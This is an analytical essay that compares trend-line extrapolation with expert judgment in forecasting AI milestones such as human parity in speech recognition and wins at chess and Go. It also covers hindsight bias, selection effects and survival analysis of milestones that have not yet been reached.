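Moore also asked speech researchers for dates. Every six years from 1997, attendees at a speech recognition workshop received a list of possible developments and wrote the year they expected each one. One item was "Speech recognition accuracy equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". Moore and Marxer (2023), in *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, give the results of all five surveys.

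| Survey | Respondents | Median year | Answered "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2020 | 9% |
| 2003 | 105 | 2030 | 19% |
| 2009 | 127 | 2035 | 19% |
| 2015 | 61 | 2030 | 4% |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 0% |

The 1997 answers to the whole list were so negative that the participants agreed not to publish them, because they feared the effect on funding agencies. The answers appeared only in 2005, with the results of the second survey. Yet the 1997 survey's median date for human-level accuracy was less than four years after Microsoft's claim, closer than the median from any later survey. The 2009 median was about eighteen years after the claim.

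The 2015 median is hard to reconcile with the Switchboard results. If the error rate took until 2030 to fall from 8% to Lippmann's 4%, it would be falling by less than 5% a year, and IBM had just reported a fall of 23% in a single year. The respondents may have had other kinds of speech in mind, since the statement did not name a test. The 2021 answers suggest this too. Four years after Microsoft had matched IBM's human baseline, the median respondent still expected it to take nine more years to match an average transcriber's accuracy. Only 21 people answered that time, but they clearly did not think success on Switchboard had settled the question.

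### An obituary for speech recognition

In May 2010 the writer Robert Fortner published the essay *Rest in Peas: The Unrecognized Death of Speech Recognition*. He wrote that accuracy on conversation had stopped improving in 2001 at about 80%, while people reached up to 98%. He thought more data and faster computers no longer helped, and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had found no change in 2006. DARPA, the US defence research agency, had stopped funding the work, and NIST had stopped measuring accuracy on conversations. Fortner concluded that progress had "clearly halted" and that machines would need something like human intelligence to go further.

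Some of his evidence was wrong. He gave 2002 as the last year of NIST's conversational tests, but researchers tested systems on new calls in 2003 and 2004. IBM's error rate of 15.2% in 2004 corresponds to an accuracy of about 85%. He may have been right about the following years. If the 2004 system would have had an error rate of about 11% on the 2000 test, the best results barely improved from 2004 to 2014.

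Critics at the time mostly defended the technology's usefulness. Speech Technology Magazine's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* objected that nobody would call aeronautical engineering dead because airliners can't reach the moon. This was a fair point about products, but it didn't show that accuracy would improve again.

Fortner's forecast failed soon afterwards, when Seide's group and others began using deep neural networks. He had assumed that the statistical approach of the previous twenty years was the only alternative to teaching machines grammar and meaning. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum had made a similar assumption. In a comment on the Language Log post of October 2016, he recalled judging in the 1980s that accurate transcription of conversation would take forty or fifty years, because a machine would first have to understand language, and he admitted that he would have bet against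 Microsoft's result. Pullum was working from memory, not a recorded forecast, but he had little reason to claim an error he hadn't made.

### Forecasts just before the claim

In May 2015, Saon and colleagues at IBM made the only known forecast that extended the error rates towards human level. After reporting an error rate of 8.0%, they wrote that, "Extrapolating from historical trends", they believed machines could reach human accuracy on the task within the next decade. They used Lippmann's 4% as the human rate. They did not show a calculation, but the line from 1995 to 2015 reaches 4% in late 2023, which is within the decade they forecast.

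Microsoft's claim came seven years before the forecast date. Most of the difference is due to the human baseline, since raising it from 4% to 5.9% on the same trend line brings the date forward by almost five years, to early 2019. Errors also fell faster than the long-run average, which accounts for the other two years or so. With the 4% baseline, the forecast may have been too optimistic, because the best published result was still 4.3% in 2022.

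The IBM team expected to need several orders of magnitude more training data, as well as more sophisticated networks, to reach human parity. They were wrong about the data. IBM's 2017 system still used about 2,000 hours of transcribed calls, and better networks alone cut the error rate from 8.0% to 5.5%.

Xuedong Huang, Microsoft's chief speech scientist, expected parity sooner. *Progress & Prospects in Speech Technology*, Moore's timeline of the field, quotes him in January 2016 as expecting it "in the next three years". Microsoft announced parity nine months later. Huang was well placed to know what was coming, yet he commented under the Language Log post that he had not believed they could reach parity that year.

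### What did parity on this test mean?

Microsoft's result of October 2016 was a tie. The difference of 0.1 percentage points on Switchboard amounts to about 21 words in 21,400. Microsoft later gave the machine's error as 5.9%, the same as the human figure, although the revised report gives 5.8%. Stolcke and Droppo found no significant difference between the human and machine error rates. The variation they report across speakers implies a standard error of about 0.4 points for the difference. If errors varied as much in IBM's study, a sample of 40 speakers was also too small to show that IBM's best transcriber, at 5.1%, was generally more accurate than its machine, at 5.5%.

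People and machines made similar errors. Both had trouble mainly with short words such as "I", "it" and "and", and the same speakers were usually hard for both. Stolcke and Droppo also showed visitors at a speech conference pairs of flawed transcripts of the same words and asked which one a person had made. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 trials, or 53%, which is not significantly better than guessing.

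The machine made one mistake that people rarely made. It often confused "uh", which speakers use to show they haven't finished, with "uh-huh", which listeners use to encourage the speaker to go on. Some of the errors counted against both people and the machine were only differences in spelling. Microsoft's transcribers were marked wrong for writing "bensi" where the official transcript had "bentsy", and its machine was marked wrong for writing "jeeze" instead of "jeez".

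A more serious concern was that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard part of the test also appeared in the training recordings, some of them in as many as eight other calls. IBM's researchers thought this helped the machines, because neural networks are very good at memorising speech patterns. Stolcke and Droppo found that the machine's error rate was higher for the other four speakers, at 7.5% compared with 5.9%. But the error rate of human transcribers, who had not trained on any of these voices, rose about as much, from 6.0% to 7.7%, so the four speakers were apparently harder to understand. Four people are too few to rule out a smaller advantage from familiar voices.

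Results on other calls suggest that the Switchboard part was unusually easy for machines. The IBM network with a 7.2% error rate on that part had error rates of 9.6% to 10.7% on four other telephone test sets, which researchers had hardly used for a decade. On one of them, the 2003 set, the network's error rate was 10.2%, while careful transcribers had disagreed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words. IBM's final system, which combined several networks, would have done better, but probably not by enough to close that gap.

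Microsoft's system, which assumed that each side of a call had only one speaker, failed most when several people shared a line. In two CallHome calls, a second person on the same side spoke briefly, and the system got 37.5% and 64.7% of those people's words wrong. Researchers who later used the test found other weaknesses in it. Those who reported the 4.3% result acknowledged that they had tuned their system on the test set and that earlier studies might have overestimated human error.

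Microsoft narrowed its claim over time. The first report was called *Achieving Human Parity*. The journal version, *Toward Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, concluded that machines were approximating human parity when they had enough training data of the same kind as the test data. In its August 2017 announcement, the company listed noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with less recorded speech as unsolved problems.

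Machines have since caught up in at least one of these conditions. In a 2011 study, *Effect of speech-intrinsic variations on human and automatic recognition of spoken phonemes*, a machine needed speech that was 15 decibels stronger relative to the noise, or about 32 times as powerful, to match people at identifying single speech sounds. In January 2025, AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions* reported that the best version of OpenAI's Whisper system outperformed human listeners on noisy English. The two studies used different tasks, so they don't show how quickly the gap closed.

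That version of Whisper had trained on more than 500 years of speech, or about 4.4 million hours. This is within the 3 to 10 million hours that one of Moore's extrapolations gave for near-zero error, although his figures were for broadcast news and the methods of 2003. People still made different mistakes from the machines. When they missed part of a sentence, they wrote down the fragments they had caught, whereas the machines were more likely to supply something for every part. Eleanor Chodroff, one of the researchers, said considerable challenges remained in almost all languages other than English.

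## Did trend lines beat expert opinion?

Forecasters who extended past scores usually came closer to the outcome than those who relied on judgment, but only four of them named a year. The table lists the dated forecasts from chess, Go and speech recognition, plus one undated forecast about images. A forecast is labeled "scores" if it extended past results such as ratings, error rates or grades, "inputs" if it was calculated from computing power or search speed, and "judgment" otherwise.

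A forecaster with one year to go should do better than one with twenty, so the last column divides the size of the error by the wait that remained:

relative error = |predicted year − outcome year| / (outcome year − year of forecast)

All figures use whole calendar years and can be off by about a year. A forecast such as "within ten years" gives a deadline rather than a specific year, so it has no error if the event happened by then. Otherwise, the error is counted from the deadline.

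| Forecaster | Made | Field | Method | Predicted | Outcome | Error in years | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy | 1986 | Chess | Scores | 1994 | 1997 | 3 early | 0.27 |
| Kurzweil | 1989 | Chess | Scores | 1998 | 1997 | 1 late | 0.13 |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Go | Scores | 2015 | 2016 | 1 early | 0.20 |
| Bostrom | 2014 | Go | Scores | 2024 | 2016 | 8 late | 4.0 |
| IBM team | 2015 | Speech | Scores | by 2025 | 2016 | – | – |
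| Deep Thought team | 1990 | Chess | Inputs | 1992 | 1997 | 5 early | 0.71 |
| Hsu | 2007 | Go | Inputs | by 2017 | 2016 | – | – |
| Hearn's calculation | 2009 | Go | Inputs | 2040 | 2016 | 24 late | 3.4 |
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | Chess | Judgment | 1968 | 1997 | 29 early | 0.74 |
| Edmonton median | 1989 | Chess | Judgment | 2000 | 1997 | 3 late | 0.38 |
| Edmonton mean | 1989 | Chess | Judgment | 2005 | 1997 | 8 late | 1.0 |
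| Adams | 1990 | Chess | Judgment | 1994 | 1997 | 3 early | 0.43 |
| Chess forum median | 1993 | Chess | Judgment | 2008 | 1997 | 11 late | 2.8 |
| López-Ortiz | 1993 | Chess | Judgment | 2022 | 1997 | 25 late | 6.3 |
| New York Times | 1997 | Go | Judgment | 2097 | 2016 | 81 late | 4.3 |
| Hearn's intuition | 2009 | Go | Judgment | 2019 | 2016 | 3 late | 0.43 |
| Coulom | 2014 | Go | Judgment | 2024 | 2016 | 8 late | 4.0 |
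| Bowling | 2015 | Go | Judgment | by 2020 | 2016 | – | – |
| Speech survey median | 1997 | Speech | Judgment | 2020 | 2016 | 4 late | 0.21 |
| Speech survey median | 2003 | Speech | Judgment | 2030 | 2016 | 14 late | 1.1 |
| Speech survey median | 2009 | Speech | Judgment | 2035 | 2016 | 19 late | 2.7 |
| Speech survey median | 2015 | Speech | Judgment | 2030 | 2016 | 14 late | 14 |
| Huang | 2016 | Speech | Judgment | by 2019 | 2016 | – | – |
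| Karpathy | 2011 | Images | Judgment | no crossing expected | 2015 | – | – |

The next table gives the median size of the error for each method. It counts the Edmonton survey once, by its median.

| Method | Forecasts scored | Median error | With the chess crossing in 2006 | Only forecasts made at least five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | 4 | 2 years | 8 years | 1 year |
| Judgment | 12 | 12.5 years | 13 years | 9 years |
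| Inputs | 2 | 14.5 years | 19 years | 14.5 years |

Forecasts extrapolated from scores rank first in every column, but their lead depends heavily on chess. If machines reached human level in chess in 2006, Kurzweil was eight years early and Levy twelve, while the Edmonton mean was only one year early and the forum median two years late. Among chess forecasts alone, the trend lines lead only narrowly, with a median error of 10 years against 12 for judgment. Dropping the late forecasts improves the trend lines' results mainly because it removes Bostrom's.

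The ranking of the other two methods is less stable. If the deadlines count as predicted dates, the median error is 5 years for inputs and 9.5 years for judgment.

Relative error also favours early forecasts, because their error can't exceed 1. Simon and Newell's forecast was 29 years too early, yet its relative error is only 0.74. A fairer measure is the longer of the predicted and actual waits divided by the shorter. By that measure, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.3 for scores, 3.7 for judgment and 4.0 for inputs.

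These forecasts are too few and too dependent on one another for a significance test. Levy and Kurzweil extrapolated nearly the same chess ratings towards the same match, so both did well because ratings rose steadily. The respondents to the speech surveys all came from the same series of workshops, and Hearn appears twice.

The four fields provide at most four independent trials. If trend lines and expert opinion were equally good, trend lines would still win in all four fields one time in sixteen, or about 6%, which is above the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Only chess and Go have dated forecasts of both kinds, and trend lines would win in both by chance one time in four.

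### Two rules that need no expertise

A trend line should at least beat a rule that ignores the scores. One such rule is to assume that the wait for human level will last as long as the record so far. If the record began in year s and the forecaster writes in year m, the predicted date is m + (m − s). Another is to always answer "ten years from now", the forecast that Simon, Newell, Coulom and Hearn each gave.

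The table shows how both rules performed on the four trend forecasts and four of the backtests. The records begin in 1966 for chess, 1991 for Go, 1995 for speech and 2010 for ImageNet.

| Trend forecast | Its error | Error of "as long as the record so far" | Error of "ten years from now" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levy, 1986 | 3 early | 9 late | 1 early |
| Kurzweil, 1989 | 1 late | 15 late | 2 late |
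| Yamashita, 2011 | 1 early | 15 late | 5 late |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 8 late | 21 late | 8 late |
| ImageNet backtest, 2011 | 14 late | 3 early | 6 late |
| ImageNet backtest, 2012 | 1 late | 1 early | 7 late |
| Speech backtest, 2000 | 9 early | 11 early | 6 early |
| Speech backtest, 2015 | 3 late | 19 late | 9 late |

Trend lines beat the first rule in six cases, tied in one and lost in one. But the rule is easy to beat late in a record, because it is exactly right halfway between the start and the event, and its error grows by two years with each year after that. All four recorded trend forecasts were made in the second half of that period. The rule's forecast also depends on where the record starts. If the Go record starts in 2006, when Monte Carlo tree search appeared, the rule's forecast from 2011 is 2016, which is exactly right.

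A fixed forecast of "ten years from now" was harder for trend lines to beat. They were more accurate than this rule four times, less accurate three times and tied with it once. On the twelve scored judgments, the rule has a median error of 6 years, about half that of the judgments themselves. It has an unfair advantage, since anyone choosing the number ten today knows that most of these forecasts were made within twenty years of the event. Even so, many experts would have been more accurate if they had said ten years.

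### Ninety-five predictions of human-level AI

A much larger collection of predictions covers machines with general human ability. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of those 95 to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range.

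Most of the predicted dates had not yet arrived, so Armstrong and Sotala could not score the predictions for accuracy and compared them with one another instead. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the other 33. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that researchers expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

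Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts, but this finding rested on a mistake. Grace (2016) explains in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how people reached their predictions, not who they were. Kurzweil, for example, appears in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong regrouped the data by occupation. Among researchers working specifically on general AI, 54% of predictions were for 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers and 47% among futurists.

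The preference for a date one or two decades away remains after the correction, although the groups are small. The study provides little evidence about trend lines, because no agreed score measures progress towards general human ability. Armstrong and Sotala cite earlier research to argue that experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. Expert judgment might fail here because someone forecasting when a program will beat a world champion does so only once or twice and then waits years for the result.

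### Technology forecasts grouped by method

Studies of technology forecasts compare methods more directly, because researchers could check the outcomes. The Tauri Group, a consultancy that later became part of Bryce, did the first two for the US Department of Defense. The first checked 310 forecasts. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) reported in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that only two of nine attributes significantly affected accuracy. Forecasts were more accurate if they used quantitative methods or covered a shorter period. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, and quantitative methods were best at predicting when.

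The second study drew 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents and could check 1,055 of them, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). Forecasts based on numerical trends again did better than those based on opinion, and six of eight methods did significantly better than a random guess.

Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, then commissioned a third study, limited to forecasts of ten years or more. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, analysed 423 of them from 16 documents, covering population, energy and the economy as well as technology. A forecast counted as a success if the predicted date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast period, so a ten-year forecast could be up to three years early or late. The table leaves out two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each.

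| Method | Forecasts | Succeeded | Event happened at some point | Average error if it happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative trends | 78 | 49% | 67% | 5.4 years |
| Qualitative trends | 36 | 42% | 69% | 7.3 years |
| Models | 107 | 38% | 59% | 5.0 years |
| Games and scenarios | 128 | 31% | 50% | 6.7 years |
| Expert opinion | 58 | 17% | 33% | 10.1 years |

The difference between quantitative trends and expert opinion is far too large to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). However, almost all the expert forecasts came from a single RAND Corporation study of 1964, and some were very vague, such as the prediction of "general immunization" against bacterial and viral diseases by 2000. The quantitative forecasts came from three documents, with success rates of 20%, 43% and 68%. Mullins may therefore have measured differences between documents as much as between methods. The events that experts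 predicted also happened less often than those predicted by anyone else, which contradicts the earlier finding that experts are best at predicting whether something will happen.

Mullins estimated that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time, more often than the experts did. She still concluded that every method beat guessing, because her test did not show that the experts were significantly worse than a random guess. That result is not evidence that they were better. Muehlhauser, who had commissioned the study for Open Philanthropy, wrote in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019) that he found its model of a random guess unconvincing.

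Unlike the earlier studies, this one found that longer forecasts were about as successful as shorter ones. The scoring rule may help explain this, since it allows a thirty-year forecast to miss by nine years.

By Mullins's rule, two of the four trend forecasts about chess and Go succeeded, compared with three of the twelve judgments and neither of the two forecasts from inputs. Levy's eight-year forecast narrowly failed because it was off by three years. The success rates of 50% for trends and 25% for judgments are similar to Mullins's, but a different result for one trend forecast would change the trend rate by 25 percentage points.

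Her results apply only partly to human-level milestones. About half of her quantitative forecasts were United Nations projections of urban and rural population, which changes slowly and doesn't depend on new inventions. Population forecasters also don't have to guess a human baseline. People tend to extend trends where good data exist, so the questions they answered this way may have been easier. Muehlhauser points out that such studies can't separate the effect of a method from other causes, because nobody assigned the methods at random.

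Forecasts about computing may be easier than most. *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002) reviewed 100 predictions from 1967 and found that fewer than half were good and timely, but about 80% of those about computers and communication were correct. Fye and colleagues also found that forecasts about computers and robots did better than others, and could not explain why.

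### Why did experts depart from the trend?

Ten of the twelve scored judgments predicted too late a date. Fye and colleagues found early and late errors equally common in technology forecasts, so the lateness may be specific to these milestones. It may also reflect when the forecasts were made, since a forecaster in 1993 could be at most four years too early about Deep Blue's 1997 win but could be too late by any amount.

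Many of the forecasters whose dates were too late, such as Hyatt and Karpathy, knew the programs' weaknesses in detail but not how much each one lowered the overall score. A rating or error rate already reflects every weakness, in proportion to how often it affects the result.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reasoned much as they did. *AI prediction case study 2* credits him with correctly arguing in 1965 that the optimism in AI would fade, and giving good reasons, such as the difficulty computers had with ambiguous language. But he also suggested that computers might be near their limit, and did not foresee that researchers would find ways around the problems he identified.

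Dramatic defeats can mislead in the same way. When Kasparov beat Deep Thought twice in October 1989, the Los Angeles Times (1989) wrote that his wins showed "how much further researchers have yet to go". But the rating gap of about 350 points implied that the machine would score only 12% against him. A forecaster should have expected the two losses, so they gave little reason to change the predicted date for human-level play.

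Working on a project can make a person's forecast too early or too late. The Deep Thought team knew how fast their next chip should be but underestimated how long it would take to build. Armstrong and Sotala note that managers often estimate project lengths well if they are not directly involved. AI Impacts adds that optimists are more likely to become experts. Coulom and Hyatt also built programs, but the dates they predicted were too late. They were struggling to improve existing programs, while the Deep Thought team was designing a much faster machine.

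Other experts doubted that the curve would continue, and they were sometimes right. Go programs did stop improving after 2012. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish progress by "grind", meaning steady work and money, from progress that needs a new insight. Progress by grind is fairly predictable, and chess ratings rose largely this way. The National Academies warn that forecasters who rely only on historical data can miss sudden changes. For example, extending the ImageNet errors of 2010 and 2011 would have missed the sharp drop that followed.

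Experts' doubts about the trend line did not help them predict when an insight would come. Armstrong and Sotala compare the problem to predicting when the Riemann hypothesis will be proved. It is a famous unsolved problem, and mathematicians rarely try to predict when it will be proved. Speech researchers did give dates, but their median prediction moved later while progress on telephone calls was slow, and moved only partly back after neural networks had lowered error rates.

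## How much of the apparent foreseeability is hindsight and selection?

The trend line through the handicap games of 2008 to 2011 pointed to AlphaGo's win in 2016, and it is easy to find for anyone who knows the result. In 2015 it was one of several lines a forecaster could have drawn, and it left out the most recent four years of results. Hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable after learning it, makes that line look like the natural choice. Selection bias can add to this, because people usually know how things turned out before they choose which fields, forecasts and methods to examine.

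### Fischhoff's experiments

Baruch Fischhoff measured hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, reprinted as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). In his first experiment, students read a 150-word account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They estimated the probability of each of four possible outcomes.

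Fischhoff assigned the students at random to five groups. One group read only the account. Each of the other four also read a final sentence presenting a different outcome as true, so three of them received a false ending. The table shows the average estimates for the Gurkha war, with 20 students in each group.

| Outcome | Students told no outcome | Students told this outcome |
|---|---|---|
| British victory (what happened) | 33.8% | 57.2% |
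| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Every group rated the ending it had been given as more likely, whether or not that ending was true. Fischhoff got the same result with a near-riot in Atlanta and two cases from psychotherapy. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read an outcome gave it a higher probability than students who had not, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Reading an outcome roughly doubled the odds students gave it.

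The outcome students read also affected which facts they considered relevant. The account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale of relevance, students who read that the British had won gave this fact 5.78, compared with 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won and 4.28 among those who read no outcome. People can judge the parts of a trend in the same way. After AlphaGo, the rapid gains of 2008–2011 look like the true rate of progress, and the stall that followed looks like a pause. If programs still needed four handicap stones today, the stall would seem more important, and the earlier gains would look like a one-time benefit from Monte Carlo tree search.

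In a second experiment, Fischhoff gave 80 students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they had not read it. They still rated it 9.2 points more likely than students who had not read it. In a third experiment, students who knew the outcome guessed the answers of students who did not, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. An analyst who asks what a sensible person would have predicted in 2011 is attempting the same task.

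People's memories of their own forecasts are also unreliable. Before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, people estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Chairman Mao. Fischhoff and a colleague later asked them to recall their estimates. When people believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had.

Fischhoff accepted that an outcome can justify some change of mind. AlphaGo's win showed that Go programs could improve much faster than they had between 2012 and 2015, but a forecaster in 2015 did not have that evidence.

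### How large is the bias?

Later research found that hindsight bias is modest on average. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined 122 studies and found a small correlation of 0.17 between knowing an outcome and judging it more likely. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average difference of 0.39 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.36 to 0.42. A correlation of 0.17 corresponds to about 0.35 standard deviations, so the two results are close. At 0.39, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. The 2004 analysis also found a smaller effect for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions.

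FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record of attempts to repeat Fischhoff's experiments, lists one success and two failures. The success, from 2021, had 890 participants and an average effect of 0.60. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated Fischhoff's second experiment with 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference, although combining all the comparisons gave a small effect of 0.12.

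Knowing about the bias does not seem to protect people from it. Guilbault and colleagues found that the effect was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), reports that warnings have no discernible effect, though helping people reconstruct their earlier point of view might help. Gloor (2024), in *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, felt that he could have foreseen several important developments he had missed in AI and Covid forecasting if he had tried a little harder, and wondered whether that feeling was hindsight bias.

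An effect of this size would not by itself make a surprising year look obvious. If a well-informed forecaster in 2015 would have given a Go program a 10% chance of beating a top player in 2016, doubling the odds, as in Fischhoff's first experiment, would raise that to 18%. But his students only estimated probabilities. Someone who backtests a trend also chooses the data, the period, the curve and the human baseline, and knowing the outcome can influence each choice, and so the result.

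### Choosing the line afterwards

The backtest tables for the four fields show how much difference that freedom makes. They contain 55 results in total, counting "never" as a result. The table below shows how many fell within a year of the field's milestone: Deep Blue's match win in 1997, AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol in 2016, the ImageNet result of February 2015 and Microsoft's parity claim of October 2016.

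| Field | Results calculated | Within a year of the event | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 15 | 6 | 1994 to 2000 |
| Go | 10 | 2 | 2014 to never |
| Images | 12 | 7 | 2014 to 2059 |
| Speech | 18 | 2 | 2007 to 2065 |

Only 17 of the 55, or 31%, came that close. Yet an analyst who published only the best line for each field would have had four dates, each within about four months of the event. The 31% doesn't measure how often trend extrapolation succeeds, because some of the lines rest on choices a careful forecaster would have avoided, such as subtracting an American chess rating from an international one. Still, the lines usually included the right date along with several wrong ones.

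Choosing a baseline afterwards also makes a milestone look more foreseeable. Nine of the twelve ImageNet dates use Karpathy's score of 5.1% before he had published it, so the real range of dates was wider than the table shows.

### Which fields and forecasts get noticed?

Studies of human-level milestones usually start with fields in which machines reached human level, which favours trend lines. Suppose that in 2000 forecasters had extended trends in ten fields and every line reached human level in 2015. If progress then continued in five fields and stalled in the other five, half the forecasts failed. An analyst who looked only at the fields where machines had succeeded would find that every forecast was right. Experts who had predicted the five stalls would get no credit, because those fields would not be in the study. This kind of selection probably partly explains the finding that ten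 of the twelve scored expert judgments were too late.

Analysts also need a long series of comparable scores, preferably with human scores on the same scale, and fields that have one tend to be easier to forecast. A shared test gives researchers a common target and encourages steady work on it, which tends to produce smoother progress. Driving has no equivalent of the Elo scale. California has required companies to report how often a person takes over from a self-driving test car, but the companies drive on different roads and can interpret the requirement differently. The success of trend lines in chess is therefore weak evidence about how well they would work in fields without comparable scores.

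Forecasts are more likely to be remembered if they came true. Yamashita's estimate that Go programs would surpass people by 2015 became widely known through a 2016 essay, when it had nearly proved right. If other Go programmers extrapolated the trend in 2011 and arrived at 2013 or 2025, nobody had much reason to write about it afterwards. Ordinary wrong forecasts are easy to forget, though a few spectacular failures are remembered, such as Simon and Newell's forecast for chess.

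When many people make predictions, some of them will be right by luck. The 43 people in the Edmonton survey provide a convenient number. Suppose each guesses independently and has a 10% chance of naming the right year or one next to it, as they would if they picked at random from a thirty-year period that includes the event. The probability that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9^43 = 0.989

or about 99%. On average, four or five of them would succeed. Real forecasters read the same articles and influence one another, so their guesses are not independent. If the 43 answers amounted to only ten independent opinions, the probability would be 65%.

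A correct date is therefore weak evidence of skill unless we know how many other people guessed. Suppose one forecaster in ten is skilled and has a 40% chance of dating the event to within a year, while the others have a 10% chance. Only about 31% of the forecasters who succeed would then be skilled. Kurzweil's chess forecast is more convincing than a lucky guess because he also gave a rate of progress that others could check, and that rate was about right.

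Selecting surprising cases makes milestones look less foreseeable. Go attracts so much attention partly because AlphaGo beat a top player years earlier than many people expected. Analysts who studied only such events would conclude that forecasters usually get milestones wrong, even if most milestones arrive when predicted.

A forecast may have been reasonable even if the outcome became a famous surprise. *Failures in technology forecasting*, an online discussion, considers the physicist Enrico Fermi, who called something that later happened a "remote possibility". If he meant a 10% chance, he may have been well calibrated, since one in ten such events should happen. To find out, we would need to know how often the other things he called remote possibilities happened.

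Go is in the usual set of examples because machines succeeded at it and because the timing was surprising. Selecting for success makes trend lines look better at prediction, while selecting for surprise does the opposite. Nobody has measured either effect, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

### Milestones that were late or never came

A list of successes leaves out missed forecasts, such as Sergey Brin's for driverless cars. In September 2012 Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people would be able to experience self-driving cars within five years, which meant by 2017. Google's sister company Waymo opened driverless rides to the public in part of the Phoenix area in October 2020, and has since expanded to other cities. Brin was three years too early if that counts as arrival. He was at least nine years too early if the milestone is a car that can drive wherever a licensed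 person can, because driverless taxis still operate only in areas their operators have chosen.

Household robots have taken longer still. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be capable of any work a man can do, which would include housework. Robot vacuum cleaners have been common since the 2000s, and companies have begun to sell humanoid robots for the home. But when 1X opened orders for its robot Neo in October 2025, it planned to have people control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. No accepted demonstration yet shows a robot doing general housework as well as a person, so Simon's forecast was at least 41 years too early.

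Statisticians call such cases censored because we know how long the wait has lasted so far, but not how long it will last in total. Leaving them out makes waits look too short, because the longest waits are the least likely to have finished. Counting them as reached today also makes waits look too short, while counting them as "never" makes waits look too long if some are reached later.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, handles this by counting each case for as long as it was under observation. Suppose that researchers set out towards ten milestones. They reached six, after 4, 6, 9, 12, 15 and 20 years. The other four remain open after 10, 16, 25 and 30 years. The usual method, the Kaplan–Meier estimate, calculates the share still open after t years as

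S(t) = product of (1 − d/n) over every time up to t at which researchers reached a milestone

Here d is the number of milestones reached at that time and n is the number still open and under observation just before it.

| Years of waiting | Still under observation (n) | Reached (d) | Estimated share still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 9 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 12 | 6 | 1 | 58% |
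| 15 | 5 | 1 | 47% |
| 20 | 3 | 1 | 31% |

The count falls from 8 to 6 between the third and fourth rows because researchers reached one milestone and another had been open for only ten years. The share of milestones still open first falls below half at 15 years, which is the estimated median wait. Using only the six completed cases would give a median of 10.5 years and suggest that researchers reach every milestone within 20 years, while the full data suggest that 31% take longer.

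The method assumes that cases leave the record for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Speech recognition shows how this assumption can fail. NIST had stopped testing systems on telephone calls by 2010, after years of slow progress. If slow fields are more likely to drop out of the record, the estimated waits will still be too short. Survival analysis also can't show whether an open milestone will be reached next year or never.

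It can't correct for a biased list of cases either. AI Impacts looked at how long famous mathematical conjectures took to prove and found a half-life of about 100 years, meaning mathematicians solve about half of the open problems each century. Its data cover problems "currently remembered as notable". A conjecture that someone proved within a month is unlikely to become famous, so the typical wait is probably shorter.

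### Describing history and simulating a forecast

Researchers can study past trends to learn how progress happened or how well a forecaster would have predicted it at the time. In *Description vs simulated prediction*, Korzekwa (2020) explains that the answers often agree but can differ widely. His main example is the time ships took to cross the Atlantic. When aircraft arrived, nobody could tell whether this time was falling along a straight line or an exponential curve. Ships kept improving afterwards, and the later data showed a straight line. On that line, ships would have needed 500 years to match the first transatlantic flight. A forecaster at the time might have assumed exponential progress and expected a much shorter wait.

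The two questions also differ when people at the time lacked information that we have now. Korzekwa doubts that anyone in 1945 knew the state of both the American and the German nuclear weapons programmes. Forecasters in 2015 did not know about DeepMind's secret match against Fan Hui.

In other cases people knew more than a trend line shows. The second transatlantic telegraph cable improved on the first by nearly as much as the first had improved on mail by ship. But the first cable worked very badly, and the second performed about as well as other good cables of its day. A sensible forecaster would have asked how soon someone would pay for another cable and get it to work normally.

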